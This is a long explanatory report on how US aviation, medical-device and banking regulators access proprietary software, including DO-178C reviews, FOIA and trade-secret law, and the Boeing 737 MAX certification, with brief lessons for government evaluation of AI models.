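# Regulator access to proprietary software in aviation, medical devices and banking, and its lessons for government evaluation of AI models

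## What regulators ask to see and why vendors hold it back

Several US federal agencies have to judge software that belongs to private companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft that fly under software control. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold, and many of those now contain programs that set a dose or read a scan. Bank supervisors check the models banks use to price loans and estimate losses. The company that wrote the software usually treats its contents as a trade secret, so officials often decide whether it is safe or sound without reading all of it, and sometimes without reading any. Governments that want to test artificial intelligence (AI) models have run into the same problem, and developers guard those models at least as closely.

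### Layers of material and modes of access

An official may see roughly four layers of a software product, and how the official gets to see them is a separate question. The outermost layer is the running product, which anyone can try out without knowing how it works. Test results record what the firm's own engineers tried and what happened. Design data is a wider category that includes requirements, architecture, design descriptions, test records and similar documents that show how engineers built and checked the software. Source code, the innermost layer, is the human-readable instructions that programmers write and then turn into a working program.

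A hypothetical low-fuel warning light for a small aircraft runs a program that reads the fuel level once a second and stamps each reading with the number of seconds since power-on. The program accepts a reading only if its stamp is later than that of the last accepted reading, and it turns the light on when the level drops below 20 litres. The programmer stored the time in 16 bits, so the counter reaches 65,535 after a little over 18 hours and then restarts from zero. After that, no new reading can have a later stamp than the last accepted one, so the program rejects every reading. If the light was off, it stays off however low the fuel gets, until someone switches the power off and on again.

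An official with the running product can drain the tank repeatedly all afternoon, and see the lamp come on each time, without meeting the fault. The test results might record two hundred successful drains. They might also show that no test ran longer than six hours, which is a reason to ask what happens in a longer run but doesn't answer the question. The official learns from the design data that the program should reject stale readings, and that nobody recorded how long the aircraft might stay powered. A good reviewer could guess the fault by this point, but the source code makes guessing unnecessary because the line that declares the counter gives its size.

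Source code also has limits as evidence. Regulators can't tell from it whether the float in the tank sticks in cold weather, or whether 20 litres is enough to reach an airfield. Checking the float requires testing a real tank in the cold. Nor can regulators confirm, just by reading the code, that the aircraft is running the same version.

The other distinction is about who keeps the material. With submission, the regulator receives a copy and keeps it. With availability on request, the firm keeps the material and must show it when asked. With inspection, officials examine it at the firm's premises, under a legal power or an agreement. Any layer can go with any of these modes. Officials who hold a copy can reread it a year later, run their own tools on it, pass it to a colleague and compare it with what the firm tells them after an accident. However, the firm no longer controls that copy.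 Material that stays with the firm is safer from leaks, but officials won't see it unless they think to ask for it.

### What the regulators can refuse or order

The FAA approves software as part of the product that contains it. Under the U.S. Code, its Administrator issues a type certificate, which approves a design, after finding that an aircraft, engine, propeller or certain kinds of equipment are properly designed, perform properly and meet the safety standards. The Administrator can run tests or require the firm seeking approval to run them. A maker of large airliners that knowingly fails to hand over safety-critical information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The U.S. Code also lets the FAA reinspect an aircraft at any time and amend, suspend or revoke a certificate, with immediate effect in an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National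 Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency. The FAA issues airworthiness directives for faults that probably affect a whole design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives*, these are binding rules, and an operator who ignores one breaks the law on every flight.

The FDA controls entry to the market for medical devices and asks for more when a device carries more risk. *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, published by the FDA, describes three main routes. A high-risk device needs premarket approval. A device of low to moderate risk goes through 510(k) notification if the applicant can point to a similar device already lawfully on sale, and through a De Novo request if there is none. The lowest-risk devices are mostly exempt from review. A device in the highest class that fails the premarket approval requirements may not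 be sold, and the FDA treats it as "adulterated", according to Clarivate, a company that sells regulatory information. The FDA must also approve any clinical study of a device that poses significant risk before the study starts, according to its *Overview of Device Regulation*. Its oversight continues after a device goes on sale, through the manufacturing rules and postmarket surveillance that the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* covers.

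Three agencies supervise banks at the federal level. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures deposits and supervises most of the remaining state banks. A bank can use most models without asking these agencies first, but it needs its supervisor's approval before using certain internal models to calculate how much capital it must hold. Examiners look at how the bank runs its business, including its models, and the agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or restrict what it does. A bank can lose its deposit insurance in the most serious cases.

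Firms open their files because of these powers. An applicant that won't show the FAA a document goes without its certificate, which an aircraft maker can hardly do without. Vendors, which supply software or models to applicants or banks, face less pressure. A vendor may have no application of its own before the regulator, and pressure from the regulator reaches it mostly through its customer. Even a strong power to refuse approval has a practical limit, because officials get only the material they know enough to ask for.

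### Trade secrets and the law on disclosure

A trade secret loses its value once competitors have it, unlike a patented invention, which is published but whose owner can sue imitators for a term of years. Firms can extend this reasoning beyond the product itself, as Boeing did when a passenger group asked for the papers behind the FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX fly again. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Senior Circuit Judge Tatel (2023) quotes Boeing's objection that competitors would gain access to its "ideas, design details, certification methods, and testing processes". The last two items concern how to get an aircraft approved, which is expensive to learn and which a rival could copy.

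One fear is that an official will leak trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), known as the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose a firm's trade secrets, processes, operations or apparatus without legal authority. This covers what they learn during an examination or investigation, so an official who only reads code at the firm's premises has the same duty as one who keeps a copy. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and loses their job. Prosecutors must show that the official knew that agency policy or the law forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. They seldom bring such cases; TRAC's page *Disclosure of confidential information generally* listed two for fiscal year 2026. This could mean that officials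 rarely leak or that prosecutors rarely charge them.

The Act covers federal staff and a few other groups, including private-sector employees formally assigned to an agency. It does not cover the employees of an outside laboratory working under an ordinary contract, so the agency has to bind them in some other way, normally through the contract.

Firms also worry about lawful disclosure. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. A document normally becomes an agency record when a firm submits it, but not if it stays in the firm's own files, which is much of the reason vendors prefer inspection to submission. Bank examination records have their own exemption. For most other commercial material, the relevant exemption is Exemption 4, which lets agencies withhold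 trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government.

Courts read the trade-secret half of Exemption 4 narrowly. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act traces the usual definition to a 1983 appeals court ruling, which described a trade secret as a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that relates directly to how a firm makes its product. Manufacturing methods and blueprints qualify, and one court protected aircraft drawings from 1935. An airbag's features and performance do not qualify, because they are facts about the finished product. *Exemption 4*, the department's training slides, lists software among the places where officials may find trade secrets. Under this definition, a vendor has a good case that its source code is a trade secret, but a much weaker case for the results of testing the finished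 program.

Such results may still count as confidential commercial information, the broader of the exemption's two categories, which the Supreme Court redefined in 2019. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a newspaper investigating food-stamp fraud wanted to know how much each shop took in from the programme. Under the leading test, which dated from 1974, information usually counted as confidential only if its release would cause the firm substantial competitive harm. The lower courts found that it would not and ordered disclosure. The Supreme Court rejected that test. As the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summary recounts, it held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The first condition is always required, but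 the Court did not decide whether the second is, because the shops met both. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required that release cause genuine harm to the owner's business. He objected that otherwise a firm and an agency could keep information from the public whenever both wished.

The Department of Justice's training slides turn the ruling into a sequence of questions. If the firm doesn't keep the information private, it is not confidential. If the firm does keep it private and the agency gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality, it is confidential. If the agency gave no assurance, officials ask whether the agency had indicated that it would publish the information. If it hadn't, the information is confidential.

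Harm has since become an issue again because of a 2016 amendment, which allows an agency to withhold a record only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Judges disagree about how much this requires. A federal judge in California reasoned that the protected interest is privacy itself, which any release destroys, so the amendment changes nothing. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, sides with the appeals court in New York, which ruled in 2022 that the agency must point to commercial or financial harm to the firm. Varadarajan also welcomes a 2023 ruling that the information must be commercial in itself, so the prospect of bad publicity is not enough. Varadarajan considers the 2019 test too deferential to firms' own habits of secrecy. This objection has force in safety regulation, where a document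 that embarrasses a firm may be the one the public most needs.

Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information, and the Trade Secrets Act can require it to. Before 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act reached at least as far as the exemption, so an agency had to withhold whatever Exemption 4 covered unless another law authorised release. The Department of Justice notes that the two may no longer match in scope, since the Supreme Court has widened the exemption. Congress has also written exceptions. For instance, the FAA may release the engineering data for an old aircraft without the owner's consent if the certificate has been inactive for three years, a diligent search has failed to find the owner, and release would improve safety.

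Exemption 4 covers only information from outside the government. In 1969 a court held that it did not cover test data on hearing aids, because government staff had produced the data with their own equipment. But Tatel and two fellow judges let the FAA withhold its own written comments on Boeing's documents, because a reader could have recovered Boeing's information from them. An agency may therefore have less power to withhold the results of its own tests than its comments on a firm's documents.

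### The same layers in an AI model

Most of this carries over to AI models, though imperfectly. The equivalent of trying out the running product is API access, in which the evaluator sends inputs to a model on the computers of its developer (the company that trained it) and receives outputs. Test results and design data correspond to model documentation, a written account of the model's purpose, method, data, testing and limits. The nearest equivalent to source code is the training code together with the training data. But someone who read all the code would still know rather little about how the model behaves, because its behaviour comes from training, not from written instructions.

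It resides in the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. They resemble the compiled program inside the fuel light more than its source code, since a person can't simply read them and a computer can run them. The light's maker sells that program with every unit, however, and a developer that offers its model only through an API never lets the weights go. Whoever copies them has the product. (Some developers publish their weights, and for those models the custody problem largely disappears.)

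An evaluator with API access depends on the developer. The developer receives every test question and may log it. Filters may sit between the evaluator and the model, and the evaluator has to trust that the model answering is the one customers will get. With the weights on its own computers, a government can test in private, examine the model's internal activity, and retrain the model to find out what it will do without its safeguards. But it needs expensive hardware and skilled staff, and it has to protect the weights from rival companies and foreign intelligence services that would want them.

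A defence ministry has extra reasons to want a model's weights. Its test questions may be classified, in which case it cannot send them to a company's servers, and it may intend to run the model on networks with no connection to the developer. It also has less formal power than a regulator like the FAA, which can ground an aircraft. The ministry is a customer, so what it can demand depends on the contract and on how badly each side wants the sale. If it dislikes the terms, it can decline to buy, but the developer can still sell to everyone else. The question is what a government evaluator, meaning a public body or a contractor acting for it that tests an AI model, should be able to see, and whether the answer should change when that body is a military buyer with no power to refuse a licence.

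## How the FAA reviews airborne software under DO-178C

The FAA's airworthiness rules cover what aircraft equipment must do and how unlikely a dangerous failure must be, but they contain almost nothing about how to write software. For that, most developers use DO-178C, a standard published in December 2011 by RTCA, a standards body whose committees bring together manufacturers and officials. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, writing, testing and controlling software, lists activities that would meet them, and describes the evidence a developer should keep. FAA reviewers spend most of their time on that evidence.

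### A voluntary standard with five levels

Advisory Circular 20-115D, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies with the rules. An applicant that chooses DO-178C must follow the circular in all applicable respects. An applicant that prefers another method must persuade the FAA to accept it, and may have to wait while staff develop a policy for that project. A developer with an established process under DO-178B, the 1992 version, may use that process for new programs if it has no known deficiencies, has already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and has not changed significantly.

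The level depends on what could happen if the software went wrong, which engineers work out in a safety assessment of the whole system.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | FAA involvement suggested by level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Medium or high |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Medium or high |
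| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Low or medium |
| D | Minor | 26 | Low |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None given |

The two objectives that apply only at Level A concern testing. One covers instructions in the compiled program that have no counterpart in the source code. The other requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a program turns on a light when a reading is fresh and the fuel is low, three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one condition false. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2^n, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. Level A also requires someone other than the author to verify the work for 30 of its objectives, compared with 18 at Level B.

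No objective sets a maximum number of faults or a failure rate. A developer that meets all 71 has done the prescribed work and can prove it, and the FAA infers from this that the program is good enough.

The FAA had not replaced this guidance by mid-2026. Its list of current documents, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, includes Advisory Circular 20-115D and Order 8110.49A, which guides its reviewers. A June status report from the FAA (2026) mentions a future Advisory Circular 20-115E, which is meant to incorporate DO-395, an unfinished supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software. The drafting committee's terms of reference, RTCA's *SC 240 TOR Rev 5* (2024), limit its work to a supplement, so it won't replace DO-178C. The supplement covers a difficult case for regulator access, because a firm that buys a ready-made program may not receive its requirements, design description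 or test records, and so can't give them to the FAA.

### What the applicant submits and what it must be able to show

Under the FAA's circular, the applicant submits the three documents listed in section 9.3 of DO-178C. The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification describes the system, its software level and how the developer intends to meet the objectives. The Software Configuration Index identifies the exact version of everything that makes up the program. The Software Accomplishment Summary, which the developer writes at the end, compares the finished work with the plan and lists problems that remain open. An official can learn a good deal about how the developer worked from these documents, but they don't contain the code itself.

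Section 9.4 of DO-178C lists the software data that belong to the type design, which is the legal description of what the FAA approves. The list includes the requirements, design description, source code, executable program, configuration index and accomplishment summary. For Level D software, it excludes the design description and source code. The FAA can therefore approve a design that includes source code without holding a copy of that code.

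The applicant should produce the remaining records when the FAA asks, along with any other data needed to show that the software meets the objectives. Section 11 of DO-178C describes 22 kinds of record, including source code, coding standards, test procedures, problem reports and the notes of the developer's quality staff. Officials can therefore ask to see source code even at Level D.

The FAA's power to impose requirements comes from Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, not from the circular, which isn't a regulation. Section 21.31 defines the type design, which includes the drawings and specifications that define a product's configuration and design features, and "any other data necessary" to judge later products of the same type by comparison (Code of Federal Regulations, *Inspection and tests*, 2013). The section doesn't mention source code, which enters the type design through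 DO-178C and the FAA's own guidance.

Section 21.33, *Inspection and tests* in the eCFR, requires every applicant to allow the FAA to make "any inspection" and any flight or ground test necessary to determine compliance. An applicant that refused to open its source code would be refusing an inspection. The applicant bears the burden of proof throughout. According to the FAA's account of its process, the applicant must show that the product complies, explain how it has shown this, and certify that it has done so, and the FAA then examines the material.

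### From the first plan to the loaded aircraft

Order 8110.49A, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), defines a review broadly. Officials may read documents, interview staff, watch the work, sample data or sit through briefings, either at their own desks or at the premises of the applicant or a supplier. They also have wide discretion over how much to do, and the order's reference to the "scope and number of software reviews, if any" implies that they may do none.

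FAA officials first decide how closely to review a project. The order includes a worksheet with 25 criteria and a maximum score of 212, and a high score means the FAA can be less involved. A Level A project that scores below 80 gets high involvement, and one that scores above 130 gets medium, which is the minimum for Level A.

The worksheet allots at most 42 points to the complexity and novelty of the system and the tools and methods behind it, and up to 55 to the capabilities of the designees (the private individuals who make findings for the FAA). A Level A project with extremely complex and novel software might score zero on all five criteria about the system, but a seasoned developer with excellent designees could still collect 170 points on the rest, enough for a suggested rating of medium involvement. Officials don't have to follow this result, since the order presents the worksheets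 only as examples and separately lists new technology among the factors to consider. Under an older edition, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), Level A and B projects that raised new policy questions typically got high involvement whatever their score.

The 2011 edition also gave examples of each level of involvement in practice. With high involvement, the FAA delegated little, made at least two visits, and received the three standard documents, all the software plans and the test results. Medium involvement meant at least one visit, but mostly desk work. With low involvement, the FAA might make no visits and do little or no desk review, while a designee approved nearly everything except the certification plan. Staff also had to consider their workload and travel budget, since an engineer with too many high-involvement projects might not have the money to visit them all. Delegation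 and limited resources can leave an agency seeing little of what it has a legal right to inspect.

The same edition divided reviews into four "stages of involvement", and engineers still use the term.

- The planning review takes place once the developer has finished most of its plans and standards. Officials check whether following them would meet the objectives.
- The development review starts when at least half of the requirements, design and code are ready. This is normally the first time that source code is on the table.
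- The verification review starts when at least half of the testing data are ready, and adds the compiled code, test procedures and results.
- The final review follows the last build of the program. Officials can see everything, but they concentrate on the index, the summary, the test results and any problems still open.

Some projects combined stages and others added more. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) explains that the agency removed the four stages from the order in April 2017 to allow flexibility. The stages are now customary, and the FAA and a developer can adapt or drop them.

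Reviewers can do much of this work at their desks if the developer sends the documents. A visit lets them talk to the programmers, use the developer's tools and see the test equipment. The FAA's current order lists nine things to settle with the software developer before a visit. The two sides agree on the scope, the dates and places, the agenda and the procedures. They identify the officials and any designees who will take part, the resources needed, and the data the developer will provide before and during the review. They also agree on when and how the developer will hear the results.

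Applicants know in advance when a review will happen and what it will cover. Under the 2011 edition of the FAA's procedure, the team leader contacted the applicant at least six weeks before the visit and gave written notice at least four weeks before. The reviewers received the plans at least ten working days before the visit. In the notice, the team leader named the objectives that the team would assess and suggested that the applicant assess itself first. A developer with a month to prepare can correct faults, which is good for safety, but it can also tidy its records.

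Once on site, the reviewers trace individual requirements through the design, code and tests. For the low-fuel light described earlier, a reviewer might start with the requirement that the program reject stale readings, then find the part of the design that deals with time stamps, the lines of code that compare them, and the test that should exercise those lines. Along the way the reviewer would see the line that declares a 16-bit counter and the record showing that no test ran longer than six hours. Tracing backwards from code to requirements is also useful, because code that leads to no requirement may do something nobody asked for.

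The 2011 edition called for reviewers to record the name and version of each item they examined, down to the source code module where that applied, and to explain how they reached each finding. A finding meant that the developer had failed to meet an objective, while an observation was a suggested improvement that the developer didn't have to address before approval. The team then briefed the developer and sent the applicant a report within six weeks. With these records, the FAA could document what its staff had read without keeping the code.

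Conformity inspection checks whether the approved program is the one in the aircraft. Before an official test, an FAA engineer asks an inspector to check that staff took the right files from the developer's controlled library, followed the approved instructions for building and loading them, and installed the correct version in the unit. Before an aircraft-level ground or flight test, the inspector either watches the loading or obtains the manufacturer's records of it. A typical check compares a checksum, a short number calculated from the loaded file, with the expected value. If the file has been damaged, the two will almost certainly differ. Nobody needs to read the code to do this, but a simple checksum protects much better against accidental errors than against deliberate substitution.

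### Designees and vendors

FAA staff do only part of this work. Federal law allows the agency to delegate it, and under the FAA's order an authorised designee may carry out both desk reviews and visits. A designated engineering representative is an individual engineer, who may be a consultant or an employee of the firm under review. An Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) gives similar powers to a company. A software designee can also sign the form that approves a version of the program for official testing, even if no FAA engineer has reviewed that version.

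Delegation eases the trade-secret problem considerably, because a designee who already works for the software developer can read all the source code without it leaving the building. But the developer also pays the designee's salary, which creates a potential conflict of interest. The FAA recognises this in its worksheet, which gives points for designees' "authority, autonomy, and independence" and for management's support of them, and one stated purpose of software reviews is to monitor designees. The arrangement is still weakest where the FAA relies on it most. A project with designees the FAA rates highly gets a higher score and therefore less FAA attention, so officials have fewer chances to notice if they misjudged the designees.

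The applicant often did not write the software, which complicates the FAA's review. The FAA arranges visits with the software developer, and its definition of a review includes work at a supplier's premises. Under the 2011 edition of the FAA's guidance, staff could score the applicant and the developer separately and had to apply whichever result called for more FAA involvement. In 2018 the FAA deleted that edition's chapter on overseeing suppliers, along with eleven others, explaining that newer circulars covered the topics or that it had simply removed them.

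Section 21.33 requires the applicant for design approval to allow inspection, but the rule for firms that hold or seek a production certificate, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections and tests*, expressly covers inspections and tests at a supplier's facility. For design approval, an aircraft maker therefore needs a contract that obliges its vendor to admit the FAA. A vendor that wants the sale will normally agree. It may be more reluctant to show its source code to the aircraft maker, which could use it to bring the work in-house or help a rival bid for the next contract.

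A vendor can also apply directly to the FAA. For many standard kinds of equipment, the agency grants the manufacturer a technical standard order authorisation, and Advisory Circular 20-115D also covers the software in that equipment. As an applicant, the vendor has its own duties to the FAA and can deal with officials without going through its customer.

### Records that stay with the applicant

The rules require applicants to submit the type design and its supporting data, yet source code rarely leaves the developer. Advisory Circular 20-179, the FAA's *Certification Data Retention Agreements and Government Records* (2013), allows a local FAA manager to let the applicant keep some or all of the records on the agency's behalf, under a signed agreement. The FAA still listed the circular as active in early 2026.

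The agreement must list the records, identify the parts the applicant considers proprietary, and specify how quickly the applicant will produce a record on request. It also names someone who can open the records at night, on weekends or on holidays. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has the same right as the FAA to examine them. If the site is too remote to visit, the applicant sends copies. The applicant must keep the records in a form the FAA can read and must not destroy them, because they are a permanent record of the certificate.

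Either side may end the agreement, but all the records must then go to the FAA, which keeps its access until the transfer is complete. The same happens if the company goes bankrupt or surrenders or loses its certificate. If the company transfers the certificate, the new holder must negotiate its own agreement or let the records go to the FAA. The circular doesn't apply to companies with an ODA, whose procedures manuals set out how they keep data.

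Under such an agreement, the retained material is the FAA's data, although the applicant keeps its intellectual property rights. This makes it harder to distinguish making data available on request from submitting it. FOIA doesn't normally cover a firm's own files, but it does cover records that another party keeps for an agency under a government records-management contract. The circular doesn't settle whether a retention agreement is such a contract. If it is, holding the code itself isn't enough for the firm to keep it from the public, and the firm needs Exemption 4.

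The circular reminds FAA staff of the Trade Secrets Act and lists circumstances in which they can release proprietary data. These include the owner's written consent, a court order, and requests that cite a statute, an agreement with another country or a written order from a higher government authority.

### A vendor's flight-control unit

In a hypothetical case, an aircraft maker applies for a type certificate for a new airliner. It buys the unit that converts the pilots' commands into movements of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, from a vendor. A wrong command could destroy the aircraft, so the software is Level A. The vendor writes the program from 4,000 detailed requirements and employs an engineer who is also an FAA designee. The project scores 140 on the worksheet, so the FAA chooses medium involvement, with one visit and the rest of its review at a desk.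 The aircraft maker has a data retention agreement.

| Item | Who keeps it | Copy at the FAA | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification plan, configuration index and accomplishment summary | Vendor and aircraft maker | Yes | FAA engineer and designee, in full |
| Development, test and quality plans | Vendor | Possibly | Designee in full, FAA engineer before the visit |
| Requirements and design description | Vendor, with some requirements at the aircraft maker | Normally no | Designee widely, FAA engineer by sample |
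| Source code | Vendor | No | Vendor's own checkers in full, designee and FAA engineer by sample |
| Test procedures and results | Vendor | Normally no | Designee widely, FAA engineer by sample |
| Problem reports and quality records | Vendor | No | Designee and FAA engineer by sample |
| Executable program | Vendor, and in the unit itself | No | Nobody reads it, but an inspector checks the version and how staff loaded it |

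Many people read the source code, but almost all of them work for the vendor. An FAA engineer may read a few hundred lines during a visit. The aircraft maker, which is legally responsible for showing that the airliner complies, may not have read any.

The retention agreement also depends on the aircraft maker's contract with its software vendor. The aircraft maker has promised the FAA that it can produce the type design data within a fixed time, but the source code is on the vendor's computers. The circular covers the bankruptcy of a certificate holder but not of a vendor, so a careful aircraft maker would arrange for a third party to hold a copy of the code.

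### How much a sample can reveal

Under the FAA's order, sampling is the "primary means" of assessing software. The order defines sampling as selecting a representative set of data for inspection or analysis. Simple probability shows how much a sample could reveal under ideal conditions.

Suppose that a fraction p of all threads from requirement to test contain a fault, and that a reviewer picks threads at random and always recognises a fault on seeing one. The chance that a single thread looks clean is 1 − p. If the picks are independent, the chance that n threads all look clean is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, the reviewer needs this figure to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

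n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. The reviewer needs about 60 samples if 5% of threads are faulty (the exact answer is 59) and about 300 if 1% are faulty.

In the flight-control unit, 5% of 4,000 requirements is 200. A reviewer who checks 60 random threads and finds no faults has good evidence that fewer than 200 are faulty, but if 100 were faulty, the review would still miss all of them about one time in five. A sample this small is very unlikely to catch an isolated fault. If exactly one of the 4,000 threads is bad, checking 60 different threads gives a 1.5% chance of finding it, and the reviewer would have to read 3,800 to reach 95%. If reviewers recognise only half of the faults they see, the effective rate is p/2 and they need twice as many samples for the same confidence.

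Sampling is therefore much better at showing whether a developer's process works than at finding a single line of code that could bring down an aircraft. If the developer routinely skips a step, such as checking code against its requirements, the omission will affect a large share of the threads, so a modest sample should expose it. The FAA relies on the developer's checks to find isolated faults and uses its own review to confirm that the developer carried out those checks.

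In practice, an experienced reviewer chooses functions that look complicated, new or dangerous, and will probably find more faults in 60 threads than a random sample would. But if the reviewer finds no faults, that result can't support an estimate of the fault rate for the whole program, because nobody knows how the chosen threads compare with the rest. The threads also aren't independent, since several may pass through the same code, and one programmer's misunderstanding can cause errors in 30 neighbouring requirements without affecting the others. A development review may take place when only half the work exists. The developer knows the date and the objectives under review, and its staff may help choose the examples.

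The formula also assumes that every fault lies on a thread the reviewer could have picked. If nobody wrote a requirement for a dangerous situation, there is no code or test to trace, and even a reviewer who followed all 4,000 threads might find them all in order. Officials then depend on the safety assessment and the applicant's account of how the system behaves. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that information was incomplete.

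## The Boeing 737 MAX: information withheld from the FAA and from the public

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered a flight-control program that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had withheld information from the FAA, and when the agency certified the aircraft in March 2017, the officials who set pilot training still believed that the program could act only in a rare test manoeuvre. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. A passenger group requested the documents behind the FAA's decision to let the aircraft fly again, but the agency withheld Boeing's information from the public, and the courts allowed it to.

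### What MCAS did

The program was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. As a result, engine thrust tended to pitch the nose up further when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. The control column also slackened in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that test pilots fly for certification but airline passengers should never experience. FAA rules require the controls to respond smoothly in that turn. Boeing considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it used software instead. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

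The first version of MCAS activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Test pilots later found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. The minimum speed at which MCAS could activate fell from about Mach 0.6 to Mach 0.2, so it could now activate in the minutes around take-off and landing.

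MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and it could activate repeatedly. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, it activated more than 20 times. Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

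### What Boeing told each FAA office

Certification engineers at the FAA judged whether the aircraft met the airworthiness standards. A separate office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, set the minimum training for pilots moving from the older 737. The two had different staff and reporting lines, and different teams at Boeing dealt with them. Boeing wanted the evaluation group to require no more than Level B training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Level D generally meant time in a full-flight simulator. (These training levels run from A, the lightest, to E, and have nothing to do with the software levels in DO-178C.)

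Boeing admitted the following facts in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, filed in January 2021. In June 2015, Boeing staff told the evaluation group that MCAS could operate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. After expanding MCAS, Boeing informed the FAA's airworthiness staff but not the evaluation group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, who led the team responsible for informing the evaluation group, noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, since nobody had told the two of them.

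Both men knew this from then on. A week later, Boeing's team returned the evaluation group's draft report and proposed deleting a reference to MCAS on the grounds that it operated outside normal flight conditions. The chief technical pilot repeated the request in January 2017, and the group agreed. Its report, published that July, required Level B training. Neither the report nor the manuals that airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS.

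On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the redesign, he had first asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The House committee couldn't establish whether he knew about the approval. Boeing's chief executive later told the committee that the company had wanted to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful.

The certification engineers learned more, but in pieces. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range on numerous occasions and that FAA staff had observed it in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA convened after the crashes that included regulators from several countries, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some other documents to describe the change. FAA engineers who read the certification documents would not have learned key details,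 such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing cited the result repeatedly in internal records between 2015 and 2018 but did not tell the FAA about it. No rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

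### What the FAA had delegated

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The agency had at first kept approval of the documents that mattered most for MCAS, including the safety assessments in the two certification plans that covered the system. In December 2016, it accepted Boeing's assessment of the stabiliser and delegated approval of that assessment to Boeing. The next month, it rejected the assessment of the flight-control computer because some information needed correcting, and delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft about two months later.

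An agency that relies on designees to review material kept at the company also depends on them to report what they find. Some of Boeing's designees knew more about MCAS than the FAA did. One asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect it, and in 2016 a designee raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. The House committee found that the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA, and found no evidence that any of the four designees who knew about the ten-second test reported it. The committee acknowledged that not every such failure to report broke an FAA rule. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

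The approved design included an alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert didn't work on most MAX aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering them after it learned of the fault, without telling the FAA or pilots. A designee who knew did not inform the FAA either. Comparing checksums may not expose this kind of fault, because an aircraft can carry exactly the program its maker intended and still lack a function in the approved design.

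### Why the FAA did not know

The FAA already had the legal power to inspect Boeing's design data. Boeing is accused of failing to volunteer information, not of refusing to show it. The source code would have shown that MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly, as would a complete design description. A reviewer reading the code would still have had to ask what happened when the sensor was wrong, and would have found nothing there about the test pilot's slow reaction.

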